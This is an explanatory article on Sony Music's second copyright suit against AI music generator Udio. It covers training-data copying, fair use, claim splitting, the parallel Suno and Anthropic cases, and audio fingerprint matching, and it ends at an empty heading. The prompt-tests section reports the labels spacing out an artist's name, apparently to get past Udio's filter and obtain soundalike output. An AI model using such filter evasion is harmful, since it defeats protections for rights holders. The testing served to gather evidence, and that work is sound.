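# Sony Music's second lawsuit against the AI music generator Udio

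## Who are Sony Music and Udio, and what are they fighting over?

On 20 July 2026, Sony Music Entertainment and nine of its subsidiary labels sued Uncharted Labs, the New York company behind the AI music generator Udio, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Sony Music's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Udio of copying 30,117 of the labels' recordings without permission to train the models that produce its music. It was Sony's second lawsuit against Udio over the same conduct. The first, which Sony brought with Universal and Warner in June 2024 ("the 2024 case"), was still open in the same court and covered 333 recordings. Three weeks before the new filing, the judge had denied Sony's request to add more than 30,000 other recordings to that case.

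In *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*, the trade publication Music Business Worldwide, which broke the story, gave a second reason why the suit was news. Sony is the only one of the three largest record companies, known as "the majors", without a licensing agreement with Udio. The other two, Universal and Warner, have settled with Udio.

Udio accepts that it built its models from a vast number of existing recordings, and that these presumably included some of the major labels' recordings. The two sides dispute whether it needed permission. Sony argues that anyone who copies recordings to build a commercial product must have a licence. Udio answers that nobody owns a musical style, and that the law has long allowed copying that the public never hears and that leads to something new.

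### The two companies

The ten Sony plaintiffs include Arista, LaFace, Zomba and Ultra, and they say that together they own or control rights in well over a million recordings. A record company pays for and promotes recording artists, then earns money by selling the recordings and licensing them to others. UMG Recordings' *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in the 2024 case, lists streaming, social media, fitness and gaming businesses among the majors' licensees. Sony regards AI training as another use it is entitled to license.

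Former researchers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, founded Udio and released a public test version on 10 April 2024. David Ding, a co-founder and its first chief executive, wanted it to make music that listeners could not tell from the work of professional producers. Another co-founder, Andrew Sanchez, now runs the company.

Udio users type a description of the music they want, which can include a genre, a theme or full lyrics, and get two audio files within seconds. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024) gives the example of early-1980s "new wave" synth-pop with an upbeat tempo and a somber feel. Paying subscribers can also upload a recording as a prompt, and users can rework a result with a "remix" feature. The service was free at first, up to 600 files a month. On 8 May 2024 Udio added subscriptions at $10 a month for 1,200 clips of 30 seconds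 each, or $30 for 4,800, which is less than one cent a clip. According to Sony Music, Udio has since adjusted the prices and allowances but still charges more to users who generate more.

The best-known Udio track is probably "BBL Drizzy", which the comedian King Willonius made in 2024. The producer Metro Boomin sampled it, and hundreds of people, including Drake, recorded over the sample. Udio cited the song to the court as evidence that its tool helps people create. Sony now cites Udio's statement as an admission that Udio's output competes in the market for commercial music.

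### How Udio made its generator

Sony Music, Udio's opponent in the lawsuit, gives the fullest public description of Udio's training process. It describes the process in stages, based partly on Udio's admissions and partly on what Sony believes about such systems in general.

Udio first collected a very large number of recordings and their descriptive data. It used some of this collection as training data, the audio from which a model derives its patterns. Next, Udio cleaned the files by removing unwanted material and converting the rest to standard formats. It then encoded them, making further copies in a form that a model can process.

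Udio then trained the model. A model of this kind consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model's output reliably reflects the patterns in the recordings. It has no hand-written rules about harmony or rhythm. Udio acknowledges "further technical refinements" after this stage but has not described them publicly. Sony suspects that these refinements used the recordings again. Once the model is finished, a user can ask for a jazz song about New York, for example, and the service generates audio based on the associations between those words and the sounds in the training data.

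All the copying that Sony complains of happens either before a user types anything or afterwards in Udio's storage, which is why much of the litigation concerns files that customers never hear.

Udio says its engineers trained a neural network on many kinds of recordings, from which the network derived statistical information, such as how drum beats tend to differ between country and hip-hop or what shape a pop song usually has. Udio also says the finished model holds no copies of any recording and does not stitch samples together. Sony disagrees and says the models have "memorized" its recordings.

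Sony separately alleges that Udio has kept the dataset of copied files as a permanent library for training later models. Udio told the court in 2024 that it had preserved all the relevant data. But a company must preserve evidence once someone sues it, so this alone doesn't show that Udio keeps the files for its own use.

Udio also has not wanted the size of the collection to become public. Sony says it contains millions of copyrighted recordings. In a declaration of 31 May 2026, Sanchez (2026) asked that the exact number of audio files stay secret, because competitors could use it to judge how much data they need to build a rival product.

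Udio made its admissions in three formal replies. It filed the first answer in August 2024 and the second, *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint*, in April 2026. It filed the third, its answer to the new lawsuit, on 27 August 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’* reports the contents of that third answer.

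| Allegation | Udio's response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Udio built its models from a vast number of recordings | Admits | Udio, August 2024 |
| Some of these belonged to the majors | "Presumably" | Udio, August 2024 |
| Udio took audio from YouTube for training | Admits | Udio, April 2026 |
| It used YT-DLP, a downloading program, to do so | Admits using YT-DLP for some of its training data | Udio, April 2026 |
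| Output that resembles a famous recording betrays training on it | Denies | Udio, April 2026 |
| A search of the training data found Sony's recordings | Denies, for lack of knowledge | Music Business Worldwide, August 2026 |

A defendant in a US court may respond that it lacks the knowledge to say whether an allegation is true, and this counts as a denial. Udio has declined to confirm Sony's findings, so Sony must prove them, but Udio has not claimed that the 30,117 recordings are missing from its data.

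### The law in outline

A piece of recorded music usually carries two copyrights. One covers the song, meaning the notes, chords and lyrics, and generally belongs to a songwriter or music publisher. The other covers the sound recording, meaning the performance captured on tape or disk, and generally belongs to a record label. For example, Universal claims Frank Sinatra's recording of "My Way", but Udio points out that the song apparently belongs to two unrelated publishers. If two bands record the same new song, there are three copyrights, one for the song and one for each recording. Both of Sony's lawsuits concern only recordings.

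The owner of a copyright has the exclusive right to reproduce the work. For sound recordings, Congress limited this right to duplication of the actual sounds, so it does not cover a new recording that imitates them, however closely. An imitation can still infringe the copyright in the song. Udio's lawyers note that this rule let Taylor Swift re-record her old albums when someone else owned the originals. The rule largely explains why the labels said outright in the 2024 case that they were not accusing Udio's output of infringing their recordings, and why Sony likewise bases the infringement claims in its new suit on the copies that Udio made for itself.

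Federal copyright originally covered only recordings made on or after 15 February 1972. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 extended federal protection to older recordings under a separate scheme. An owner who wants statutory damages, which are sums per work within a range set by law, must first list these older recordings with the US Copyright Office. Sony says it has listed all the pre-1972 recordings in the suit, and it brings a separate claim for them.

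Udio's main defence is fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The party that copied has to prove it. Judges weigh four factors from the Copyright Act:

1. The purpose and character of the use: what the copier wanted the work for, whether the use was commercial, and whether it served a new purpose or merely replaced the original.
2. The nature of the work: creative works such as music get stronger protection than factual ones.
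3. The amount taken: copying a whole work is harder to justify than copying a small part.
4. The effect on the market: whether the use, if it became widespread, would reduce what the original can earn, including from licences.

No single fair use factor settles the matter, but Sony argues that all four favour it. Udio relies on cases in which courts allowed "intermediate" copying, where a company copied protected works to build a product that did not itself infringe. In one of these, the court let Google copy entire libraries of books to make a searchable index.

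Sony's third claim is that Udio violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Sony says Udio circumvented such a measure by "stream ripping", or saving a permanent copy of audio that a service offers only for streaming. Circumvention is illegal whatever the person does with the work afterwards, so this claim does not depend on the reproduction right. Sony also says fair use is no defence to it.

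A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out its allegations. The defendant responds to each allegation in an answer and adds its defences. In the next stage, discovery, each side must give the other its evidence. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a judge can grant when the facts that matter are not genuinely disputed. Neither the allegations in a complaint nor the defences in an answer are findings by the court.

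### The first lawsuit, from 2024 to spring 2026

On 25 April 2024, fifteen days after Udio's launch, the labels wrote to the company, telling it to stop copying their recordings and asking for a complete list of its training materials. Their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), took part in the exchange. Udio supplied no list and, according to the labels, called its training data a trade secret. It also replied that the copying would be fair use if the RIAA's suppositions about the data were correct, which it did not admit.

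On 24 June 2024, twelve companies belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner sued Udio. (Udio's answer gives the date as 25 June.) They had no access to the training data, so they had to argue from the output. They had found prompts that made Udio produce tracks resembling famous recordings, and inferred that it must have trained on those recordings. The majors also sued Suno, Udio's main rival, in a parallel case in federal court in Massachusetts.

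Udio answered on 1 August 2024. It disputed the labels' inference, since hundreds of recordings of "My Way" exist and any of them could have supplied the melody. But it also wrote that the case was "not a 'whodunnit'", because its data probably did contain many other Universal recordings, and the labels could check in discovery. Udio preferred to contest the law, claiming fair use and accusing the labels of copyright misuse, a defence that can stop an owner from enforcing a copyright while using it to suppress competition. Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* quotes the RIAA's response that the defendants had "finally admitted their massive unlicensed copying of artists' recordings". That was a fair reading of the facts Udio had conceded, though Udio had not conceded that the copying was unlawful.

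Discovery took up much of 2025. Udio demanded proof that the labels owned the recordings in the suit. In *Joint Statement re RFPs in Udio case Mar 4 2025* (2025), it asked the judge to make them hand over documents including the agreements behind "works made for hire", recordings that legally count as the label's own creation rather than the artist's. If a label could not show that it owned a recording, its claim over that recording would fail. The labels gained access to Udio's source code and training data on 20 March 2025, in secured rooms at the office of Udio's lawyers.

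On 6 October 2025 the labels filed an amended complaint that newly accused Udio of obtaining its copies by stream ripping them from YouTube. Universal settled with Udio that month and formally dropped its claims on 5 November; Warner dropped its own on 25 November. Udio asked the court to dismiss the YouTube claim, but Judge Alvin K. Hellerstein refused on 15 April 2026 because Sony had alleged enough for it to go forward, Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported. Two weeks later Udio filed the answer in which it admitted using YouTube and YT-DLP. By then three Sony companies were the only plaintiffs left.

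## Why did Sony file a second lawsuit instead of enlarging the first?

Sony tried to enlarge the first lawsuit on 22 May 2026, when it asked Judge Hellerstein for permission to add more than 30,000 recordings to the 333 already in the 2024 case. He refused on 29 June, mainly because the additions would delay a decision on fair use, but he also wrote that Sony did not have to pursue every recording in that lawsuit. The number of recordings matters because statutory damages rise with it, and the 2026 case covers about ninety times as many as the 2024 case.

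### The request to add 30,000 recordings

After the early weeks of a case, a plaintiff needs the other side's consent or the judge's permission to change its complaint. Under Rule 15(a)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, judges should give permission "when justice so requires", and courts apply this standard generously. The usual grounds for refusing are undue delay, bad faith, unfair prejudice to the opponent and futility, meaning that the new claim would fail anyway. A federal court listed some of these grounds in *Order Granting 54 Motion for Leave to File an Amended Complaint* (2024). An amendment can cause prejudice by creating new problems of proof, or by changing the plaintiff's theory in a way that makes the case harder to defend, as the US District Court for the Southern District of New York noted in *Julian v. Only What You Need, Inc* (2025).

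Once a deadline in the court's schedule has passed, a party may have to meet a stricter test and show good cause for changing the schedule. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut, following the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont), balanced this requirement against the generous rule. In *Sacerdote v. New York University* (2021), however, the Second Circuit limited the good-cause test to schedules that forbid any amendment after a certain date. The 25 March 2025 deadline in the 2024 case applied only to amendments made without permission, so Sony had a sound basis for relying on the generous rule.

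That date fell five days after the labels first gained access to Udio's training data, so they could hardly have searched it in time. Sony Music said in its *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026) that it had been diligent in identifying the extra works and that its claim over them was plainly viable. It also argued that adding the works would be efficient, because the claim over them rested on the same facts as the existing complaint. Sony said the change would not prejudice Udio, since the court would at most have to extend the deadline for producing documents, then set for 26 June 2026.

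Sony also offered a compromise in which the judge would allow the new recordings into the case but postpone all evidence about who owned them until after both sides had filed their summary judgment motions on fair use. Udio had already demanded detailed proof of ownership for the recordings in the case, and repeating that process for 30,000 more was the most obvious burden of adding them.

The labels blamed Udio for the short original list. They had compiled it through "a highly manual and burdensome process" because the AI companies would not disclose what they had copied, according to Complete Music Update's *Judge should block major label attempts to expand track lists* (2026). This explains why Sony did not name 30,000 recordings in 2024. It is a weaker explanation for the fourteen months between Sony's first access to the data and its motion, though Sony had to work through an enormous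 collection in a secured room before it could choose which matches to sue over.

Udio opposed the motion, objecting that the change would "effectively start discovery over from scratch" for tens of thousands of works and several new parties (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Sony Music expands Udio lawsuit*). Udio wanted a ruling on fair use first and said the expansion would delay that ruling by months.

### The judge's refusal

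Hellerstein sided with Udio. *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) quotes his finding that the additions would require producing and reviewing many more documents, cause further disputes and "materially alter the scope of the case before me". He also wrote that the expansion would prejudice Udio "by delaying the resolution of the legal questions at the heart of this matter", as quoted in *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs* (Todd, 2026).

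Hellerstein rejected the new claims for reasons of timing and fairness, not because he found them weak. He accepted that Sony had the right to stop infringement of all its works and recover damages for them, but added that "there is no requirement that it be done in this lawsuit". Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) suggests that Sony took this as an invitation to file another suit if it wanted larger damages. Sony quotes the passage in its new complaint and describes the filing as consistent with the ruling.

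Press reports give three different totals for the recordings:

- **30,442** is the number of works that Sony's motion said the proposed complaint covered.
- **30,304** is the approximate number in the text of that proposed complaint, as Wieduwilt quotes it.
- **30,117** is the number in the complaint that Sony filed on 20 July.

Sources disagree about whether 30,442 included the original 333. MLex's *US judge rejects Sony's request to expand AI copyright case against Udio* (2026) describes 30,442 as the number to be added, while Complete Music Update treats it as the new total. If it was the total, subtracting 333 leaves 30,109, only eight fewer than the exact figure of 30,117 in the 2026 case. That makes Complete Music Update's reading more likely, but it does not explain the difference of eight or the figure of 30,304. Sony may have revised its list between drafts.

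### The new complaint and Udio's answer

Only three Sony companies remain as plaintiffs in the 2024 case: Sony Music Entertainment, Arista Music and Arista Records. The 2026 case adds seven Sony labels: Alamo, LaFace, Records Label, Sony Music Entertainment US Latin, Ultra, Volcano and Zomba. Each plaintiff has to own or control the recordings it sues over, so Sony needed more plaintiffs to sue over a longer list of recordings from its whole catalogue.

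Sony Music makes three claims: one for recordings made since February 1972, one for older recordings and one for circumventing YouTube's protections. All three rest largely on the account of Udio's training that the labels gave in the 2024 case, but Sony can now cite its own search of the training data, Udio's admissions and Udio's licences with other music companies.

The complaint also names ten unknown defendants, "John Does 1-10", as the 2024 case does. Sony describes them as people or companies that may have copied recordings themselves, helped Udio compile its data, encouraged the copying, or supervised and profited from it. Plaintiffs use such placeholders when they expect to learn the names in discovery. For now they have little practical effect, because Sony accuses only Udio of specific conduct in each of its three claims and has not pleaded a separate claim for helping someone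 else infringe.

Sony calls the 30,117 recordings a "non-exhaustive" sample and reserves the right to add more. It says its search found hundreds of thousands of matches. Wieduwilt reports that Sony had told Hellerstein it was limiting the list to keep the litigation orderly. If Sony tries to add works late in the 2026 case, Udio can make the same objections that succeeded in June.

In its answer of 27 August, Music Business Worldwide reports, Udio repeated its fair use and misuse defences. It also raised several narrower points:

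- The labels have suffered no provable injury from the alleged copying.
- They cannot bring the YouTube claim, because the statute allows only a "person injured" by circumvention to sue and they are not such persons.
- Any infringement was innocent, which would allow the court to reduce the damages.
- A jury should not decide every one of Sony's claims.

Udio asked the court to dismiss the whole case permanently and make Sony pay Udio's legal costs. In the 2024 case, Udio had first tried to have the YouTube claim dismissed, but it did not do so this time. Another attempt was unlikely to succeed after Hellerstein's ruling in April.

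### Can Sony sue twice over the same conduct?

Courts generally expect a plaintiff to bring all its claims about one set of events together. The Second Circuit applied this rule in *Curtis v. Citibank* (2000), whose history resembles Sony's. Employees who had sued the bank for race discrimination asked to expand their complaint. The judge refused because they had asked too late, so they filed a second lawsuit in the same court. The appeals court held that a plaintiff has no right to run two cases at once on the same subject against the same defendant, and that a judge may dismiss the duplicate. Otherwise a plaintiff could get around a refusal to amend by paying another filing fee. But it let the employees continue with claims about events that happened after they had filed the original case.

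Udio could make a respectable argument from *Curtis*. Sony accuses it of collecting one body of data and training its models on it, and Sony said in its May motion that the added works rested on "the same underlying facts". Seven of the plaintiffs are new, but they all belong to Sony Music Entertainment, which is a plaintiff in both cases. Courts can treat closely connected companies as one party for this purpose.

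Sony can reply that each recording has its own copyright, and that copying one does not establish that Udio copied another. It can also argue that if Udio has reused its stored recordings for new models since June 2024, as Sony suspects, that copying falls within the exception for later events.

Hellerstein's remark is probably Sony's best protection. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Judgments*, a summary of American law that courts often rely on, a plaintiff may split a claim if the judge in the original case expressly reserved the plaintiff's right to bring the rest later. Udio could argue that "no requirement that it be done in this lawsuit" only describes the 2024 case and does not expressly permit a second one. Even so, a judge in the same court would find it awkward to dismiss the new case after Sony had followed what looks like a colleague's suggestion. Under *Curtis*, the judge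 could also pause the new case or join it to the old one instead of dismissing it.

The time limit is a smaller obstacle. A copyright owner has three years to sue after its claim arises, and in the Second Circuit that period normally starts when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. Even counting from Udio's launch in April 2024, Sony had until April 2027 and filed almost nine months before then. The Second Circuit does not count from the date of each copy, a rule that could exclude anything Udio copied before 20 July 2023.

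The same limit gave Sony a practical reason not to wait for a fair use ruling in the 2024 case. Discovery was still unfinished in the summer of 2026, so that ruling could easily come after April 2027, when Udio could argue that claims over the other recordings were too late. Filing in July removed most of that risk, even if the new case then sits idle.

Music Business Worldwide's account of Udio's answer does not mention claim splitting or the time limit. A defendant must normally raise such defences in its answer or lose them, although judges often allow the answer to be amended. If Udio did leave them out, it may have thought they would not help it much. Dismissal for claim splitting would not settle whether training is fair use, and Udio told Hellerstein it wanted a quick ruling on that question.

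### How a ruling on 333 recordings could decide the other 30,117

A fair use ruling in one case could also settle the question in the other. Under issue preclusion, a party that has fully litigated a question and lost cannot reopen it in a later case. The doctrine applies only if the question is the same in both cases, the first court decided it, and that decision was necessary to a final judgment.

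If Udio loses on fair use in the 2024 case, Sony would argue that Udio cannot raise the defence again, because it obtained and used the other recordings in the same way and for the same purpose. The seven new labels could also use the ruling, because US courts often let new plaintiffs hold a defendant to an issue it has already lost.

If Udio wins the 2024 case, the judgment would bind the three Sony companies that are parties to it. The other seven could argue that it doesn't bind them because they weren't parties. This argument would probably fail if Sony Music Entertainment, their parent, controlled the litigation for the whole group, although courts are more cautious about binding a company that wasn't a party than one that has already lost.

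How strong the effect is depends on what the judge decides. A ruling that training a music generator is fair use regardless of the recording would cover all 30,117 recordings. A ruling based on market evidence for particular recordings or genres would carry over less easily, because large amounts of AI-made background music might hurt some recordings but not others. If the judge denies both sides summary judgment because the facts are in dispute, there will be nothing to carry over until after a trial.

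Even if Sony won completely on fair use, it would still have to show, for each recording, that it owns the recording and that Udio copied it. The court would also need to set damages. Hellerstein kept this work out of the 2024 case, and a ruling for Udio on fair use would make most of it unnecessary.

A ruling on YouTube's protections could also carry over from one case to the other. The choice of song should not affect whether those protections legally control access to recordings or whether Udio's downloading program circumvented them. Fair use may not be a defence to circumvention, so both cases could continue on the YouTube claim even if Udio wins on training.

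### The same strategy against Suno and Anthropic

Universal and Sony asked to enlarge their case against Suno a day before Sony filed its motion against Udio, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit* reported. The two cases then proceeded almost identically.

| | Sony against Udio | Universal and Sony against Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in the 2024 lawsuit | 333 | 560 |
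| Motion to add recordings | 22 May 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| Works named in the motion | 30,442 | 61,026 |
| Judge's refusal | 29 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| New lawsuit | 20 July 2026 | 18 September 2026 |
| Recordings in the new lawsuit | 30,117 | 60,202 |
| Defendant's answer | 27 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 |

Within days, Suno sent Hellerstein's ruling to F. Dennis Saylor, the judge in its own case in Massachusetts. It argued that Saylor had even more reason to refuse, because the labels there wanted to add twice as many recordings and lawyers had already begun questioning witnesses. Saylor agreed that the labels should not expand the case. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026) quotes him as saying that the scale of an alleged infringement "is not a defense", but that 61,026 more works would have "obvious consequences of complexity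 and delay". He expected a decision on fair use to resolve most of the dispute, and thought Suno was entitled to a timely one.

Saylor said more explicitly than Hellerstein that the labels could bring the additional works in a separate lawsuit, which would probably come to him. According to *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, he regarded parallel lawsuits as the better of two unappealing options.

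The labels took up the suggestion a month later and filed a second suit against Suno. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) lists the same three types of claim as in Sony's new case against Udio and confirms that the court assigned the suit to Saylor. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports the labels' further argument that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newer v6 models on unlicensed music. This allegation gives the labels a reason for a new lawsuit beyond the longer list of recordings, because Suno had not yet built those models when the labels first sued in June 2024.

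Suno's response has gone further than Udio's. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that in its answer of 20 October, Suno repeated that it had used YT-DLP to take training audio from YouTube. It also pleaded fair use and copyright misuse. Ten days later it asked Saylor to pause the new case until he rules on fair use in the original one. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno argued that the original case may settle whether training was fair use, whether the labels can rely on market dilution (harm from a flood of competing AI-made music), and whether YouTube's encryption counts as a protection under the law. Suno pointed out that in August Saylor himself had mentioned a pause, and said it was preserving its data.

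No ruling on that request had emerged by early December. If Saylor grants it, the labels will get roughly the compromise Sony offered Hellerstein in May: the extra recordings will be safely before the court, and the costly evidence about them will be postponed. Because the cases would remain separate, Suno could still obtain a final judgment on the 560 recordings, and defend it on appeal, without waiting for the other 60,202.

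Music publishers had used the strategy earlier against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Concord and other publishers first sued in 2023 over song lyrics. After Judge Eumi Lee refused to let them enlarge that complaint, they filed another in January 2026, and both cases went to Lee, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Judge Hellerstein denies leave to amend to add 30,000 songs* (2026). The new complaint listed more works and added a claim that Anthropic had illegally downloaded lyrics.

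Anthropic asked Lee in March to pause the newer case until she had decided key issues in the older one. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the publishers were repeating the "same infringement theories already being litigated". The coverage doesn't make clear whether Lee granted the request, but litigation has continued. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes the publishers opposing a motion to dismiss what appears to be the newer suit, which concerns sheet music and songbooks. Lee has also heard argument on fair use in the lyrics case, where she called Anthropic's position "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

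### Where the two Udio cases stood in early December 2026

The 2024 case was still in discovery. On 1 December the court extended Udio's deadline to hand over a sample of its logs of user prompts and the resulting tracks from 20 November to 18 December. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that Sony and Udio requested the extension together, and that it was their second for the sample alone. The court had granted ten other extensions before those two.

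Judge Jeannette A. Vargas issued the order. Hellerstein was still the judge when he refused the amendment on 29 June, and Sony's July complaint still had his initials in the case number, so Vargas probably replaced him after that. The coverage doesn't include the exact date or the reason.

The court has adjourned all conferences in the 2024 case without setting new dates. Sony and Udio had first expected to finish producing documents on 26 June, then on 25 August, and to seek summary judgment on fair use after that. There is therefore no public date for the quick ruling that Hellerstein wanted to protect. In the original Suno case, Saylor has set deadlines of 28 January 2027 for initial expert reports and 22 June 2027 for summary judgment motions. A Massachusetts ruling would not bind a New York judge, but it may well be the first decision on whether fair use covers a music generator of this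 kind.

Udio's answer of 27 August is the latest reported step in the 2026 case, and the reports do not name the judge. Chat GPT Is Eating the World predicted in July that both Udio cases would end up before one judge, as the Anthropic cases had. Hellerstein was the obvious candidate then. Vargas now has the 2024 case, so a judge who did not write the June ruling may have to decide how much permission that ruling gave Sony.

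## How did Sony find its recordings in Udio's training data, and what does a match prove?

Sony found its recordings by comparing audio fingerprints of files from Udio's training data with a database of known recordings. An audio fingerprint is a compact numerical summary of how a recording sounds. A match is good evidence that Udio had a copy of the recording, but it doesn't show by itself that Udio trained a model on that copy or that Sony owns the recording. It is still far better evidence than the labels had in June 2024, when they could only type prompts into Udio and listen to the results.

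### The prompt tests

Sony Music's *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026) describes those early tests. The labels wrote prompts that hinted at a famous recording through its decade, subject, genre and artist. They also entered lyrics, which made it easier to hear whether Udio had reproduced the melody or rhythm.

For "Billie Jean", the labels asked Udio for a 1983 song by "an American singer and dancer" and supplied some of Michael Jackson's lyrics. Udio returned a track called "Midnight Denial". Its melody began on a different note of the scale, but the labels found its rhythm and contour very similar. They also got 12 tracks with parts of Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". For one of these, they typed Carey's name with spaces between the letters, presumably to get past a filter. They say that track's chords and melody were virtually identical to the original on every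 line but one. Another prompt asked for "an artist that rhymes with Truce Stringbean". The labels say even a devoted Bruce Springsteen fan would struggle to tell the resulting voice from his.

The labels supported some of these comparisons with sheet music. They put both tunes in the same key, then marked notes in red if they matched in both pitch and rhythm, and in orange if they matched in only one.

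Some Udio users had already found a similar trick. On 17 April 2024, a week after the launch, one of them pasted RateYourMusic's description of an album by the rapper Bladee into Udio, which returned an imitation of Bladee's voice. The post about it drew a million views. Udio removed several such tracks within three hours. It also temporarily switched off "Manual Mode", a setting that sends prompts to the model without rewriting them. When other people publicised Carey imitations, Udio replied that their creator had "simply exploited a bug in the system that we already fixed".

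The labels argued that such close resemblance would be impossible unless Udio had trained on the original recordings. That claim is too strong for melodies, which a model could learn from cover versions. Udio made this objection about "My Way", and Law360 reports that Suno made it about "Johnny B. Goode". A close imitation of Carey's voice is stronger evidence, because a cover of her Christmas song doesn't contain her voice. It suggests that Udio had some of her own recordings, but doesn't show which ones.

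The tests were much weaker as evidence of scale. The labels found their prompts by trial and error, and the complaint doesn't say how many attempts failed. Twelve Carey soundalikes from 20 attempts would be much stronger evidence than twelve from 20,000. The labels also focused on hits, which probably appear many times in any large collection of online audio. They could hardly have repeated this work for a catalogue of more than a million recordings.

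### How Sony searched the files

The labels got access to the training data in March 2025. According to a court memorandum by Udio (2026), only lawyers could see the data, on designated computers without internet access, and with few exceptions no copy could leave the room. The labels therefore could not simply upload the files to a recognition service.

Sony Music says it made fingerprints of the files and sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, a company that identifies copyrighted audio for online services. Audible Magic builds its fingerprint database from recordings that record companies supply. Sony says Audible Magic has a copy of every recording in the 2026 case.

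Audible Magic's exact method is proprietary. But Shazam, the app that identifies songs from a few seconds of sound, uses a method that Avery Wang, one of its founders, published in 2003. It works roughly as follows:

1. The software divides a recording into very short slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice.
2. It keeps only the peaks, meaning the points that are stronger than everything around them. Peaks tend to survive background noise and file compression.
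3. It pairs each peak with several that follow soon afterwards. For each pair, it stores the two frequencies, the time between them and the point in the recording where the pair occurs.
4. It does the same for the unknown file and looks for pairs that also appear in the database.
5. It checks whether the shared pairs line up in time.

The last step matters most because a single pair can easily occur in two unrelated recordings. In an invented example, a pair of peaks at 1,200 and 1,850 hertz occurs 62 seconds into a stored recording and 5 seconds into the unknown file, a difference of 57 seconds. If 200 other pairs also differ by 57 seconds, the unknown file almost certainly contains that recording, starting from 57 seconds into the recording.

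A method like this recognises a recording rather than a song. When another singer performs "My Way", the notes fall at slightly different moments and the peaks no longer line up. If Audible Magic's system is similarly precise, Udio's objection to the prompt tests doesn't apply to its matches.

A matching file might be a remix, a DJ set or a video with the recording playing in the background, rather than an ordinary copy of the track. Record companies also reissue the same performance on albums, singles and compilations, so a fingerprint may match several entries in a label's catalogue.

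### What the search found

Sony's complaint describes its "hundreds of thousands" of matches as audio files in one passage and as copyrighted works in another. The two totals could differ considerably, because one recording often appears on YouTube as an official video, a lyric video and several fan uploads.

It is also unclear how many files Sony compared. The complaint describes fingerprinting the files in Udio's training data, without mentioning any exceptions. But a footnote in Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio's Motion* (2026) mentions a number of recordings that Sony had "identified in Udio's training data" and provided to Audible Magic. Sony may have narrowed the collection first, perhaps by file name, or the footnote may just be loosely worded.

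Sony then reviewed the matches and chose 30,117 recordings to sue over, but it hasn't explained how it picked them. It may have based the choice partly on ownership, since the matches include recordings that belong to affiliates of the ten plaintiffs.

### How many matches could be wrong?

Sony offers two reasons to trust Audible Magic. In a 2010 ruling against the file-sharing service LimeWire, a federal court called Audible Magic's technology "the most effective available means" of filtering copyrighted audio by its content. Udio also uses Audible Magic, which Music Business Worldwide reports watermarks Udio's output and helps stop users from uploading music they don't own.

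This makes it awkward for Udio to attack the technology in general, but neither point shows how often it is wrong. A wrong match also does more harm in court, where Udio may have to pay for a recording it never copied, than in an upload filter, where it annoys a user whose upload is blocked.

If 1 in 10,000 matches were wrong, about three of the 30,117 recordings in the suit would be there by mistake. If 1 in 100 were wrong, about 300 would be.

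The number of wrong matches also depends on what the error rate measures. If 1 in 10,000 is the chance that a file with no Sony recording in it matches one anyway, and Sony tested 10 million such files, there would be 1,000 wrong matches instead of 30.

Experts could check the matches by listening to a random sample. If they found no mistakes in 300 matches, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the matches were wrong. To show with the same confidence that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000, they would have to listen to about 30,000 matches, nearly the entire list.

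Errors on this scale would remove individual recordings from the case but wouldn't weaken the rest of it much. Udio hasn't publicly identified any errors. In August 2026 it denied Sony's results only on the ground that it lacked knowledge of them. But Udio has the files and a working relationship with Audible Magic, so it could presumably run the same comparison. That position will be harder to maintain once the two sides exchange expert reports.

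### From a match to infringement

For each recording, Sony claims that a file of it was in Udio's data, that Udio copied it, that Udio used it for training, and that Sony owns the rights. A correct match proves that the file was in Udio's data.

A match makes copying hard to deny, since a stored file is itself a copy. But it doesn't show where a particular file came from. The source matters mainly for the claim that Udio circumvented YouTube's protections, because Udio has admitted using YT-DLP for only some of its data.

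Proving that Udio trained on a recording requires separate evidence. By Sony's own account, Udio trained its models on only part of what it had collected, so a recording could have been collected but not used for training. Udio's source code and processing records might show what happened to it.

Sony doesn't strictly need to prove training to show infringement, because making an unauthorised copy is enough unless Udio has a defence. Training matters more to Udio's fair use defence, which justifies the copying by what the models learned from the recordings. That justification fits poorly with a file that Udio downloaded and kept but never trained on, so Sony might even do better on fair use with some of those files.

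### Proving ownership

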